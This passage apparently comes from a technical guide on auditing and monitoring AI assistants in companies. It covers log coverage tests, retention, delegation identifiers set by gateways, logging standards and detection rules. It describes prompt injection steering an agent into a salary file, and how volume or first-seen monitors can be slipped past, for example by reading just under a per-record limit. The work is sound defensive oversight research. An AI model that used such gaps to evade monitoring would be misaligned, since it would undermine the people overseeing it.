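Neither percentage measures how much of the real activity the company can see. Employees might ask Copilot about files thousands of times a month, while an administrator changes an agent's authentication twice a year. The company should therefore keep the result for each action as well as the total.

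The vendor's list can be wrong too. Datadog originally reported five missing events, but Microsoft decided that it was logging the fifth as intended and corrected its documentation. The list may also omit actions that matter to the company, such as blocking a prebuilt agent. An administrator can add these actions to the test to see whether they leave a record.

#### Why one successful test proves little

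Suppose a service fails to log an event one time in five. A single test would still succeed 80% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that every attempt succeeds is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

Here, n is the number of attempts. With five attempts, the company has a 33% chance of missing the fault, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. The table gives the number of attempts needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

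| Share of events the service fails to log | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Real failures may not be independent. A fault might affect one group of servers for a day, in which case 14 attempts in the same hour would add little to the first. A company learns more by spreading its attempts over several days and accounts.

An organisation should also repeat the test on a schedule, since a cloud service can change without the customer noticing. Datadog confirmed on 15 October that all four events were working, but reported two of them missing 29 days later. A company that tested only once a year could have relied on the outdated October result for months.

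### How long records last and what they cost

Each service deletes its records at a different time. The table shows when records of Dana's request on 5 October 2026 would expire under the default rules.

| Record | Kept for | Dana's record expires |
|---|---|---|
| Entra's own sign-in logs, with P1 or P2 | 30 days | 4 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform | 30 days | 4 November 2026 |
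| Google's email log search | 30 days | 4 November 2026 |
| CopilotInteraction | 180 days | 3 April 2027 |
| Microsoft 365 audit records of mail and files, without an E5 licence | 180 days | 3 April 2027 |
| Anthropic's downloadable audit log | 180 days | 3 April 2027 |
| Google's Gmail, Drive, Gemini and OAuth logs | 6 months | Early April 2027 |
| Microsoft 365 audit records of mail and files, with an E5 licence | 1 year | 5 October 2027 |
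| Anthropic's Activity Feed | 6 years | 5 October 2032 |

With an E5 licence, Microsoft keeps records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra for one year by default, and all others for 180 days. Copilot's records are in a separate category, or "workload", so they should expire after 180 days even if Dana has E5. From April to October 2027, the company could still have its ordinary mail and file records but no CopilotInteraction record of what Copilot read.

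With E5, a company can prevent this by setting a custom retention policy that keeps Copilot's records for a year, and a paid add-on allows up to ten years. A custom policy takes priority over the default even if it keeps records for less time, so an old policy that keeps Exchange records for 30 days would delete them 11 months early. The administration page doesn't display the default policy, which makes such a conflict easier to miss.

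The company has to set its retention policy in advance, because a new policy doesn't change the expiry date of records already in the log. If an investigator needs records that are about to expire, the company should export them.

Some organisations need to keep logs for much longer. ASD, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommends keeping some types of log data for at least seven years.

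OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs for only 30 days, so a company has little time to save them. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes log files that customers can download within minutes of an event. OpenAI advises customers who want to keep the data longer to download it continuously, and warns that they can't recover deleted data. If the supplier's terms turned up at a competitor six weeks after Dana used ChatGPT, a company that hadn't downloaded the logs could no longer get them.

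#### Charges for outside AI applications

Microsoft includes audit records for its own Copilots in the subscription. For outside AI applications, it charges $15 per million records and keeps them for 180 days. *New Purview pricing options for protecting AI apps and agents* (RudraMitra, 2025) announced this price, which hasn't changed since.

At that price, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If 500 employees each sent 20 prompts a day to outside chatbots, that would be 220,000 prompts in a month of 22 working days. At one record per prompt, the audit charge would be $3.30.

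RudraMitra gives a price of $0.50 per 10,000 requests for the network monitoring that detects the prompts, and Microsoft normally counts a prompt and its answer as two requests. The same prompts would therefore cost another $22 a month if a monitoring policy covered all of them.

A company is more likely to have a gap because nobody set up the billing these records require. In 2025, Microsoft warned companies testing the pay-as-you-go features that the features would stop working on 30 June unless the tenant had a linked Azure subscription. If records of outside AI use end on that date, an investigator should check the billing before concluding that employees stopped using chatbots.

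### Evidence that disappears first after unsanctioned AI use

If Dana pasted the contract into a public chatbot without approval, the company might have no vendor record to request. It would depend on its own network logs and her computer, where evidence can disappear quickly.

Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* is an interview with Brandy Wityak, who leads work on complex incidents at the security company LevelBlue. ("Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without approval.) Wityak says that the first records to disappear are probably firewall logs of connections to services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that these logs are often gone by the time a company calls in her team.

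She thinks the connections are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when. They are better evidence of the time than of the content, because traffic to these services is normally encrypted. A firewall record could show that Dana's laptop sent a large amount of data to a chatbot at 09:14, but it probably wouldn't show that the data included the contract.

Evidence in a computer's memory is even more fragile, because anything the employee does afterwards can overwrite it. Wityak's team therefore asks the company to secure the employee's computer first, and to preserve any logs of user activity before newer entries replace them.

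Companies also overestimate how complete their logs are. Wityak describes clients who took three days to discover that they couldn't find the logs her team had requested, or had never stored them. Others believed they were logging certain events but weren't. She gives no figures, and her clients needed outside help, so they may be less prepared than most companies. A coverage test could reveal the same problems before an incident.

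The test also creates a written list of known gaps, which a regulator might later read. Wityak has seen companies get into trouble with regulators and insurers because they had documented a necessary control and never introduced it. She recommends recording why the company has postponed a fix, what protects the company in the meantime and when it will review the decision.

### What an absent record can show

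An absent record is useful evidence only if the service would probably have logged the event, the record should still exist, and the search would have found it. The investigator can then estimate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose the other evidence suggests a 50% chance that Copilot read the contract. If c is the chance that such a read would leave a record the investigator could find, the chance that Copilot read the contract despite the absence is:

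(1 − c) ÷ (2 − c)

| Chance of finding a record if Copilot read the file | Chance that it read the file, given no record |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 5% |
| 80% | About 17% |
| 50% | About 33% |
| 0% | 50% |

In the last row, logging was off, so the investigator can learn nothing from the empty search result. The value of c has to come from repeated tests of the same action, because a company's overall coverage might be 95% even if it never records this particular event. The tests should also be close in date to the incident, because a successful test in October 2026 is weak evidence about Copilot's file records in July 2025.

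Checking another log can help if it could have recorded the same event. If two logs each have an 80% chance of containing a record, and their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the event is 4%. This calculation does not hold if the investigator searches both logs through one SIEM that stopped receiving data that day.

An investigator should report which logs they searched, the dates those logs cover and when the company last tested them. The report can accurately say "We found no record that Copilot opened the contract" for every row of the table. Saying "Copilot did not open the contract" would be too strong even for the first row, where about one such conclusion in 20 would be wrong.

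## Can everything an assistant did for one request be reconstructed?

Ordinary logs alone are usually not enough to reconstruct everything an assistant did for one request. Even if they record every action, they may not show which request each action belonged to. To make that link reliable, the company has to attach an identifier to each action while the assistant is working.

Gmail's record doesn't show which of Dana's two sessions opened the "Salary review" email. Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that agents' logs have this problem in general. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company whose software collects and analyses logs.

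Mishra and Sharad use "delegation" for the authority a person gives an agent, which can outlast any single run of a program. If Dana's agent crashes halfway through the invoice comparison and finishes it an hour later, both runs belong to one delegation.

### One log, several explanations

An agent's logs contain events, details of each event and sometimes links between events. The links usually come from a trace, in which steps that led to one another share an identifier.

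Mishra and Sharad's proposition is that if none of this data identifies the delegation, at least two different ways of assigning events to delegations produce exactly the same logs. Their proof treats logging as a function that leaves the assignment out:

F(events, links, details, assignment) = (events, links, details)

Moving an event from one delegation to another changes the assignment but not the right-hand side, so an investigator who has only the right-hand side can't tell which assignment is correct.

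The paper illustrates this with six events from one agent working under two delegations at once. The last three columns show which delegation, 1 or 2, each event would belong to.

| Event | Trace | Grouped by trace | Grouped by tool | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a file in Drive | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Read messages in Slack | B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Read another file in Drive | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
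| 4. Read a page in Confluence, a company wiki | B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Post in Slack | B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Write a file in Drive | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Mishra and Sharad present grouping by trace and grouping by tool as competing explanations, but their example as printed doesn't prove their point. All the Drive events are in trace A and all the others are in trace B, so both methods give the same answer.

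The last column groups the same events differently. In delegation 1, the agent reads a file and some messages and posts an update. In delegation 2, it reads a file and a wiki page and writes a report. This could happen if the agent ran two background processes, each with its own trace, and both processes worked on both tasks. The log would be the same. Six events can be divided between two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each delegation has at least one event.

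A second example in the paper works as intended. An agent reads two documents, searches Slack, posts in Slack, and writes a report. Each of these five events has its own trace. Grouping the events by time gives one task, by tool gives two, and by trace gives five.

The proof is correct, but its result follows directly from leaving the delegation out of the log. It doesn't show that investigators will often be wrong, because other details can make one explanation much more likely. For example, the subject line of invoice email 4 connected that email to Dana's comparison. A vendor's transcript with message IDs might settle which explanation is correct. The practical question is how inaccurate approximate methods are without such a transcript.

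### Why a trace or session number doesn't settle it

An obvious solution is to give each task a session number and search for that number. Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why this can fail:

- **Separate systems.** If Dana's agent passes the contract to a specialist agent on another platform, that platform may start its own session.
- **Retries.** If the agent fails and starts again, one delegation can produce several sessions.
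- **No family tree.** A single number can't show that the specialist's work came from Dana's original request.

A session number can also cover more than one request. Dana's questions about the invoice and the holiday rota may share the same session number, just as they may share a token identifier in Microsoft's logs.

Some published advice still relies on traces for this purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents record every task they pass to one another. Its sample record includes a workflow number, and it records the chain of delegation by identifying the step that made each call. The workflow number would group Dana's actions correctly if every agent copied it, including after a retry. But the sample has no field for the person who made the request, so an investigator would have to find Dana's name elsewhere.

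### How approximate methods performed in a simulation

Mishra and Sharad tested three ways of grouping events without a delegation identifier. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents that shared a million files. Each delegation produced 20 to 500 events, and 10% to 40% of users had at least two delegations running at once. Only 60% to 80% of events had a trace identifier.

The experiment covered three workflows, each run 3,000 times. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results. In the second, an agent passes work to other agents. In the third, an agent fails, backtracks and tries again.

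The three methods were:

- **Trace only.** Events with the same trace identifier form a group. If an event has none, the method uses a session or task number, or leaves the event on its own.
- **Time window.** Events that happen close together form a group. Mishra and Sharad tried windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes and reported the best result for each workflow.
- **Hybrid.** This method starts with traces and sessions, then merges groups using the time, user, agent and tool. Mishra and Sharad consider it the closest to what companies do with a SIEM today.

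#### Recall

Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method puts in the right group:

recall = events correctly grouped with the delegation ÷ all events in the delegation

The table gives the median, with the 5th percentile in brackets. A 5th percentile of 0.79 means that about one delegation in 20 had a recall of 0.79 or less.

| Method | Parallel reading | Several agents | Repeated attempts |
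|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.50) | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Time window | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) | 1 (0.68) |
| Hybrid | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

Grouping by trace did very badly in two workflows because a typical delegation was split into many unconnected pieces, with a median of 35 for parallel reading and 55 for repeated attempts. An investigator who followed one trace would have found only a small part of the work.

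In the workflow with several agents, each delegation formed a single connected trace. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this was a coincidence of their setup. The workflow therefore didn't test one of the main difficulties they describe, in which a second agent's work appears in a separate trace.

The hybrid's perfect recall scores don't show that it kept requests separate, because a method can also reach 100% recall by grouping too many events together. Suppose Dana's invoice request produces 7 actions and a second request produces 13. A method that puts all 20 in one group has a recall of 7 ÷ 7 = 100% for the invoice request, although only 7 of the 20 actions (35%) belong to it. This second percentage is called precision, and Mishra and Sharad don't report it. An investigator needs both figures, because low precision could lead the company to attribute one request's actions to another.

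#### Ambiguity

Mishra and Sharad also report median ambiguity. They define ambiguity as the number of groupings that fit the logs, so a value of 1 means only one grouping fits.

| Method | Parallel reading | Several agents | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time window | 169 | 10,856 | 130 |
| Hybrid | 1,543 | 107,718 | 1,107 |

An answer with low ambiguity can still be wrong. For parallel reading, grouping by trace had an ambiguity of 1, meaning it gave a single answer, but that answer was usually wrong because it usually included only 6% of a delegation's events.

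The ambiguity figures are also hard to interpret. All three methods used the same logs, so they should have had the same ambiguity by Mishra and Sharad's definition. The figures differ, so they must also depend on each method's rules, but the definition doesn't explain how. This makes them weak evidence of how many explanations a real investigator would have to consider.

#### Conflicts between the text and the results

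The paper's text and results table list different methods for two figures. The 0.79 recall for parallel reading is the hybrid's result in the text but the time window's in the table. The ambiguity of 10,856 is listed under grouping by trace in the text but under the time window in the table.

The table is more believable for the second figure, because the text says elsewhere that traces and delegations matched in the workflow with several agents. That fits an ambiguity of 1 for grouping by trace.

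The first conflict matters more because Mishra and Sharad use the 0.79 to argue that even the strongest existing method sometimes misses events. If the table is right, the hybrid had perfect recall even at the 5th percentile in every workflow. Their case against it would depend on the ambiguity figures and a precision problem they describe but don't measure.

#### The proposed method's perfect score

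Mishra and Sharad's own method has an ambiguity and a recall of 1 for every event it covers. They acknowledge that this is true by construction, because the method attaches the correct delegation to each event as it happens. The experiment therefore tests only the alternatives.

The perfect score also excludes events that the method doesn't cover. In the simulation, each call had an 80% chance of passing through the component that attaches the identifier. At that rate, the chance of recording all seven of Dana's actions would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. It would be about 70% at the 95% coverage in Mishra and Sharad's smaller test, which used real tool calls.

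### A gateway that labels each action

The component that attaches the identifier is a gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools. It could be a separate server, a program that runs beside the agent or a software library inside it. Each time the agent calls a tool, the gateway does four things:

1. **It identifies the delegation.** For a new task, it creates a delegation identifier and links it to the authenticated person who made the request.
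2. **It passes the identifier on.** Later calls for the task get the same identifier. If the agent gives work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can get its own identifier with a link to the original.
3. **It translates the action.** Different tools may call the same action "get", "download" or "readFile", and the gateway records all three as "read".
4. **It marks missing information.** If it can't tell which delegation a call belongs to, it records the call as "unbound" or "unknown".

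Suppose Dana asks the invoice agent for the comparison, and the invoice agent asks a contract agent to read the contract. An invented gateway record, with field names from the paper, might contain the following:

```
time:                  2026-10-05T09:14:12Z
event_id:              event-6
delegation_id:         delegation-42
delegation_parent_id:  delegation-41
principal.user_id:     dana@example.com
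agent.agent_id:        contract-agent
tool.name:             sharepoint
action.semantic:       read
action.outcome:        success
resource.id:           file-1
```

Delegation 41 is Dana's original request, and delegation 42 is the part that the invoice agent passed on. An investigator can search for delegation 41 and everything that came from it, without guessing from timestamps which events are related. The `act` claim in a token can also identify both agents, but it doesn't show which of Dana's requests they were working on.

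The gateway has to create the identifiers, because a faulty agent that could choose its own might label its actions with another employee's request. Mishra and Sharad therefore treat any labels from the agent as hints and rely on what the gateway observed.

Marking missing information matters because a blank field could mean either that nobody delegated the action or that the gateway failed to record the delegation. An investigator who sees an "unbound" label at least knows that the gateway received the call and couldn't identify its source.

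#### Choices the company still has to make

The precision of a delegation identifier depends on the company's rule for creating one. If the gateway creates a new identifier for each request, Dana's invoice comparison and her holiday rota will have different identifiers. If it creates one when she connects the assistant and keeps it for months, a search for that identifier will return everything the assistant did in that time.

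The company should also require more fields than the paper does. The paper makes the tool name and action type compulsory but the identifier of the file or message optional, so a record could meet the minimum and still show only that an agent read something in SharePoint.

Shared work is also hard to reconstruct because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, chains of delegation can merge as well as branch. If the contract agent reads the contract once for both the invoice comparison and a renewal, the action has two parents, but the record format has space for only one. The company could either add a field for further parents or have the agent read the file once for each task.

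Permissions can also change during a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one valid chain of authority remains. If Dana cancelled the invoice comparison, the contract agent could therefore continue to work on the renewal. To check whether a later action was authorised, an investigator would need a record of the cancellation as well as the delegation identifiers.

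#### Storage, delay and effort

In the smaller test, the extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes. At a million agent actions a day, the additional 247 bytes per record would take up about 90 GB a year before compression or backups.

The gateway added a median of 0.01 milliseconds to each tool call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Mishra and Sharad measured this in a local test and expect the delay to rise in a large deployment. A gateway on a separate server would also add network time.

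They also counted the steps needed to write a search, such as combining two logs or matching user names. Searches needed 5 to 14 steps without delegation identifiers and 1 to 3 with them. Both kinds took about the same time to run. The counts are plausible, but they come from the method's designers and not from a test with analysts.

### What the gateway can't show

A gateway records only the calls that pass through it. Whether a company can use one depends on how its assistants reach their data.

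| Type of assistant | Can the company's own gateway record its actions? |
|---|---|
| Built into Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace | Probably not, because the provider's servers fetch the data |
| Outside service connected through an API | Only if the company can route the service's calls through the gateway |
| Agent with its own identity | Yes, if the company controls where the agent runs |
| Agent on the employee's computer | Its tool calls, if the company requires the gateway, but not its clicks in a browser |

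For Copilot and Gemini, the company would therefore depend on Microsoft or Google to add a delegation identifier to their logs.

Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the gateway's records with a list of tools it should cover, because a tool with no records may reveal a gap. But the agent may simply not have used that tool. The absence of records is more informative if the company's network blocks every route except the gateway.

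An investigator also has to match the gateway's record with the mail or file service's own log, which is better evidence of what the service provided. In Graeber's investigation, Microsoft's mail log and Graph activity log contained the same ClientRequestId. If the gateway also stored that value, an investigator could connect Dana's delegation to a particular email. However, a company should test whether the value appears for the actions it cares about.

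The identifier doesn't show why the agent acted. If a prompt injection in a supplier's email made the agent open "Salary review", the gateway would correctly list the action under Dana's delegation, although she never wanted it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where information came from and where it went. The second could lead an investigator to the supplier's email.

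A company can test a gateway by running two requests at once in a test account. Each request could ask about a different set of five known emails and include a sub-agent and a deliberate failure. The company can then calculate recall and precision for both requests across all the actions, including those that didn't pass through the gateway.

### Measuring whether the chain is complete

A delegation identifier shows which actions belong together. An investigator may also want to know every person, agent and tool involved in each action. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define a measure of this called attribution completeness:

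attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all actions

For Dana's request, a full chain might run from Dana to the invoice agent, then to the contract agent, the file tool and SharePoint. Suppose the logs contain all seven actions taken for the request, but the entry for opening the contract names the contract agent and not the invoice agent or Dana. If the other six chains are complete, attribution completeness is 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%.

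Nian and colleagues also measure whether the log covers each stage of a task, including retries and approvals. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a rule blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval. A log of only the final email would omit the blocked attempt. Even with a delegation identifier, an investigator would see that attempt only if the gateway recorded blocked calls.

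Nian and colleagues prove a result similar to Mishra and Sharad's. If a company's rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a log with no approval field can't show whether Dana approved an email, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't deep, but it gives companies a useful way to design a log, which is to start with the questions they will need to answer.

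#### Evidence from a working gateway

Nian and colleagues also report tests of Aegis, a gateway that some of them helped build. It checks each tool call before allowing it and stores the tool's name, its inputs and outputs, and the decision. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. This is much longer than the delay in Mishra and Sharad's test, but it includes a network round trip and a scan of each call's contents. It is still short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

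Aegis also signs its records and links each to the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. Mishra and Sharad leave this protection to the company. A delegation identifier is weak evidence if an administrator could have edited the record without leaving a trace.

But Aegis recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of agents and people responsible for the call. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how a gateway could capture that chain without requiring all agent software to use one record format. Mishra and Sharad's answer depends on a common format, and on each sub-agent either passing on the identifier or getting one from a gateway. This may be practical inside one company, but it is harder when the contract agent belongs to a supplier.

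#### Recovering a chain without logs

Another tool from Nian's group is designed to identify which agent wrote a piece of text when the logs are gone. It adds a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's text, which an investigator with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the small units of text that models produce) to the correct agent. In a separate test with all agent names removed, its accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods.

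This might show which agent wrote the summary for Priya, but not which emails the agent opened. The company also has to add the pattern before the agent writes anything, so the method can't help with incidents involving unmarked text.

All three tools in *Auditable Agents* come from its own authors, who acknowledge that they haven't tested a complete audit on one deployed system. The results show that parts of the approach can work, but not that a company can already reconstruct what an assistant did for every request.

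### Logging standards for agents

Delegation identifiers would be more useful if vendors recorded them the same way. Two widely used logging standards have added support for AI, but neither appears to define a delegation identifier yet.

#### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry can carry a company's own delegation identifier from one service to the next. Mishra and Sharad point out that OpenTelemetry doesn't define who may create the identifier or how a sub-agent's identifier relates to the original. If two vendors used a field called `delegation_id`, one could create a new value for each request and the other a new value each day.

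OpenTelemetry's rules for naming AI events are also still changing. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.39 added names for MCP events and version 1.41 added one for starting a workflow. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the rules for agents as "Development". Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved its AI rules to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. A company that uses these rules should record which version it follows, because a later change to a field's name could break its searches.

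#### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* describes version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, which added a set of fields for AI. Tenzir's documentation and a copy of the format published by lmodel both divide these fields into two main parts, one for the model and one for the context of a message.

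The message context can label a participant as a user, an assistant, an agent or a tool, among other roles. These labels could help separate Dana's actions from her agent's, but they don't show which request the agent was working on. A company could add its own delegation field, though other companies' software might not support it.

An example from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, puts a planning agent's name in the OCSF field for the user. If a company did this with the invoice agent, it would need another field for Dana. The example links events with a correlation number in the same format as a trace identifier, so it could have the same weaknesses as grouping by trace.

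OCSF's maintainers have begun working with OpenTelemetry's to align the two standards. A shared delegation field would help, but AWS doesn't mention one when describing the maintainers' plans.

#### Newer proposals

Other projects deal with the chain of authority more directly. CoSAI, an industry group for AI security, is developing a standard that links a person, the authority they gave and the particular copy of the agent that acts. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a tree of linked records to keep responsibility clear when one agent passes work to another. Its experiment used a simulated purchasing task and mainly counted broken rules, so it provides little evidence of how well investigators could use the tree.

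For now, a company that needs to reconstruct requests has to define its own delegation field. Keeping the person, the agent, the delegation and the trace in separate fields can make it easier to move to a common standard later.

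## Which monitoring designs detect unwanted access?

No single monitoring design detects every kind of unwanted access by an AI assistant. A rule that raises an alert when a new application reads an employee's mail can detect an assistant the company never approved, but it won't detect an approved assistant opening the wrong email. Published tests also suggest that most alerts will be false, because unwanted access is rare compared with ordinary use.

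A company first has to decide which events it wants to detect.

| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| An unapproved assistant reads company data | Dana connects an assistant that nobody has reviewed |
| An approved assistant reads beyond its task | It opens "Salary review" while comparing invoices |
| A prompt injection steers an assistant | A supplier's email makes it send the contract to an outside address |
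| A person misuses an assistant | Someone with Dana's password asks Copilot for everything about an acquisition |

Only the use of an unapproved assistant is easy to define using log fields, because the company can compare application IDs with a list of approved ones. The other events depend on what Dana asked for or was entitled to do, which mail and file logs don't record. Most rules therefore look for unusual activity. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, defines this kind of detection as identifying departures from normal or expected behaviour. Such rules can flag harmless activity and miss harmful access that looks normal.

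### First-seen rules

A first-seen rule raises an alert when a combination of values appears in a log for the first time. Elastic's *Microsoft Graph Email Access by Unusual User and Client* checks the Graph activity log for new combinations of application, user and network operator among successful mail requests.

If Dana connected an unapproved assistant, its first request for her mail could trigger the rule. But the rule could also raise an alert for each of 500 employees who connect an approved assistant, because each employee creates a new combination. Elastic lists newly approved applications and developer tools such as Visual Studio Code as likely sources of false alarms. It suggests allowlisting trusted applications, which reduces false alarms but prevents the rule from detecting misuse of those applications.

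Elastic designed the rule to find stolen tokens, so it misses several things that matter for AI assistants:

- **Applications with their own secret.** The rule covers only applications that sign in without one. Anthropic's remote connector uses server credentials, so its requests shouldn't match.
- **Agents with application permissions.** The rule requires a user's token.
- **Sent mail.** The rule requires response code 200, but Graph returns 202 when it accepts an email for sending.
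- **General searches.** The rule checks addresses under `/me/` and `/users/`, so it ignores `/search/query`.

A company could copy the rule, remove the sign-in condition and write a separate rule for sending email. It should also check whether the search uses the time of the request or the time the log entry arrived. The rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes, but Graph log entries can take up to two hours to arrive, so a search by request time will miss late entries.

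Elastic's similar rule for the mailbox log excludes more than 100 application IDs. Elastic warns that attackers also use Microsoft's own applications after stealing tokens, and the rule would miss an attacker who used an excluded one.

### Unapproved agents on employees' computers

A first-seen rule won't find an agent that works through Dana's own browser, because the application in the log doesn't change. The company has to look for the agent on her computer.

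In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program they wrote to detect AI agents. They compared it with two simple rules that flag programs with an encrypted internet connection and a command shell, which runs typed commands. Many agents have both, but so does ordinary software.

To show the problem, Canale and Soulis gave each of three test agents a "behavioural twin" that did the same things but contacted a service unrelated to AI. For example, one agent was a Python script that kept a command shell open and contacted Anthropic, and its twin contacted a public index of Python software instead.

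| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Script interpreter with a connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both simple rules flagged all three twins. Agent Detector avoided this by identifying the service each program contacted, partly from the names of websites Windows had recently looked up.

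Canale and Soulis warn that their test results overstate how well Agent Detector works, because they scanned each agent seconds after it started and had used some of the test cases to correct earlier errors. For some AI providers, Windows keeps the name for only one to five minutes, while Agent Detector normally scans once an hour. An agent that holds one connection open all morning could therefore go undetected. In a separate test with 40 scans at random times, the program detected a briefly connected agent in 15 of them. It also missed an agent running inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

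Finding an agent doesn't show that it read company mail. It gives the company a reason to ask Dana what she uses it for.

### Volume rules

A volume rule raises an alert when an account or application accesses more items than a set limit. Version 1 of Elastic's *Excessive Microsoft 365 Mailbox Items Accessed* sets the limit at 100 items in a single MailItemsAccessed record. It also raises an alert if Exchange has flagged the mailbox as throttled, though that flag may no longer appear.

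The limit applies to each record, and Exchange groups access over two minutes. An assistant that read 50 emails a minute could reach 100 in one record and trigger the rule. At 49 a minute, each record would contain 98, and the assistant could read 23,520 emails in an eight-hour day without an alert. An assistant that used several network addresses could read faster without triggering the rule, because Exchange would split its access among more records. A company can detect such access by counting the distinct message IDs each application accesses in a day.

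Elastic lists data migrations, automated scripts and helpdesk staff as likely sources of false alarms. AI assistants belong on that list too, since an employee might reasonably ask one to summarize a folder of 300 emails. Setting a separate limit for each application, based on what employees normally use it for, would help.

Volume rules are best at detecting bulk collection, such as an intruder using Copilot to read 200 files, if they count the items in each Copilot record. They can't detect Copilot reading a single email it shouldn't, because an email titled "Salary review" adds one to the count, just as an invoice does.

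### Content and injection flags

Some rules use warnings in the assistant's own records. For example, a company can raise an alert when a Copilot record flags an attempted jailbreak or a suspected prompt injection, or shows that Copilot read an item with a sensitivity label.

Analysts can search for Copilot activity in Microsoft's CloudAppEvents table, but Lepakshi's instructions for doing so are inconsistent. Lepakshi recommends filtering on the field ActionType in the text but uses ActivityType in the sample query, and the application names also differ between the two. An analyst should first find a known Copilot interaction in the table and copy the field and application names from it.

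A company can also search the prompts themselves. Splunk demonstrates this by exporting Copilot conversations through eDiscovery and searching them for several kinds of attack. One category, information extraction, includes phrases such as "explain step-by-step". An employee could type that when asking how a supplier calculated an invoice, so the phrase alone is a poor reason for an alert. Splunk used attack prompts chosen for the demonstration and gives no false-alarm rate.

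Searching Dana's prompts also won't find an injection in a supplier's email, because she didn't write it. A detector has to examine the text the assistant retrieves.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors of this kind, though not Microsoft's. Liu replayed the correct steps for tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, calendars and banking, so that every result without a planted attack was known to be harmless. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 78.5% on AgentDojo and reached 93.1% on a second set of simulated tasks. One widely available detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score for an injection.

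A detector's results on one test also did not reliably predict its results on another. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2% in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on material from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on AgentDojo, caught 82% there but only 38% on BIPIA. A company should therefore test a detector on the kind of text its own assistants retrieve.

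### The drift check

Mishra and Sharad propose a check for whether an assistant's work is starting to go beyond the original task. The check uses gateway records that include a delegation identifier and doesn't need the text of prompts or documents.

For each request, the check builds a list of combinations, each with four parts: the kind of tool, the action, the kind of resource and its sensitivity label. The combinations from the early part of the task form a baseline. The check raises an alert if both of these are true:

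1. A new, high-impact combination appears that is not in the baseline.
2. The records contain no new approval that extends what the agent may do.

#### The sales-summary example

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the company's fourth-quarter sales. The table shows the agent's four steps, with invented labels. The first two steps are the baseline.

| Step | Tool | Action | Resource | Label | Result |
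|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the sales spreadsheet | Files | Read | Spreadsheet | Internal | Baseline |
| 2. Looks up customer segments | Customer database | Search | Customer record | Internal | Baseline |
| 3. Reads the employee pay table | Staff database | Read | Pay record | Restricted | New |
| 4. Posts a detailed breakdown in a broad Slack channel | Messaging | Share | Message | Restricted | New |

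Looking up customer segments is a plausible part of the task, but reading pay records is not, and posting the breakdown could spread them. If nobody approved either the reading or the posting, and the check runs while the agent is working, it could raise an alert at step 3, before the agent posts anything.

The result depends on choices that Mishra and Sharad leave to the company. If the baseline included the first three steps, the check would treat the pay table as normal. The company also has to decide what counts as high impact, for which Mishra and Sharad give two examples, sharing something externally and writing to a sensitive resource. The agent in the sales summary does neither, unless the Slack channel includes outsiders, so a company that used only those examples could miss both suspicious steps.

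#### False alarms

Many legitimate tasks end with a new kind of action. For example, Dana's assistant reads emails and a contract, then emails Priya a summary. The summary is the first item the assistant shares, so a strict check for new kinds of action would flag it even though Dana asked for it.

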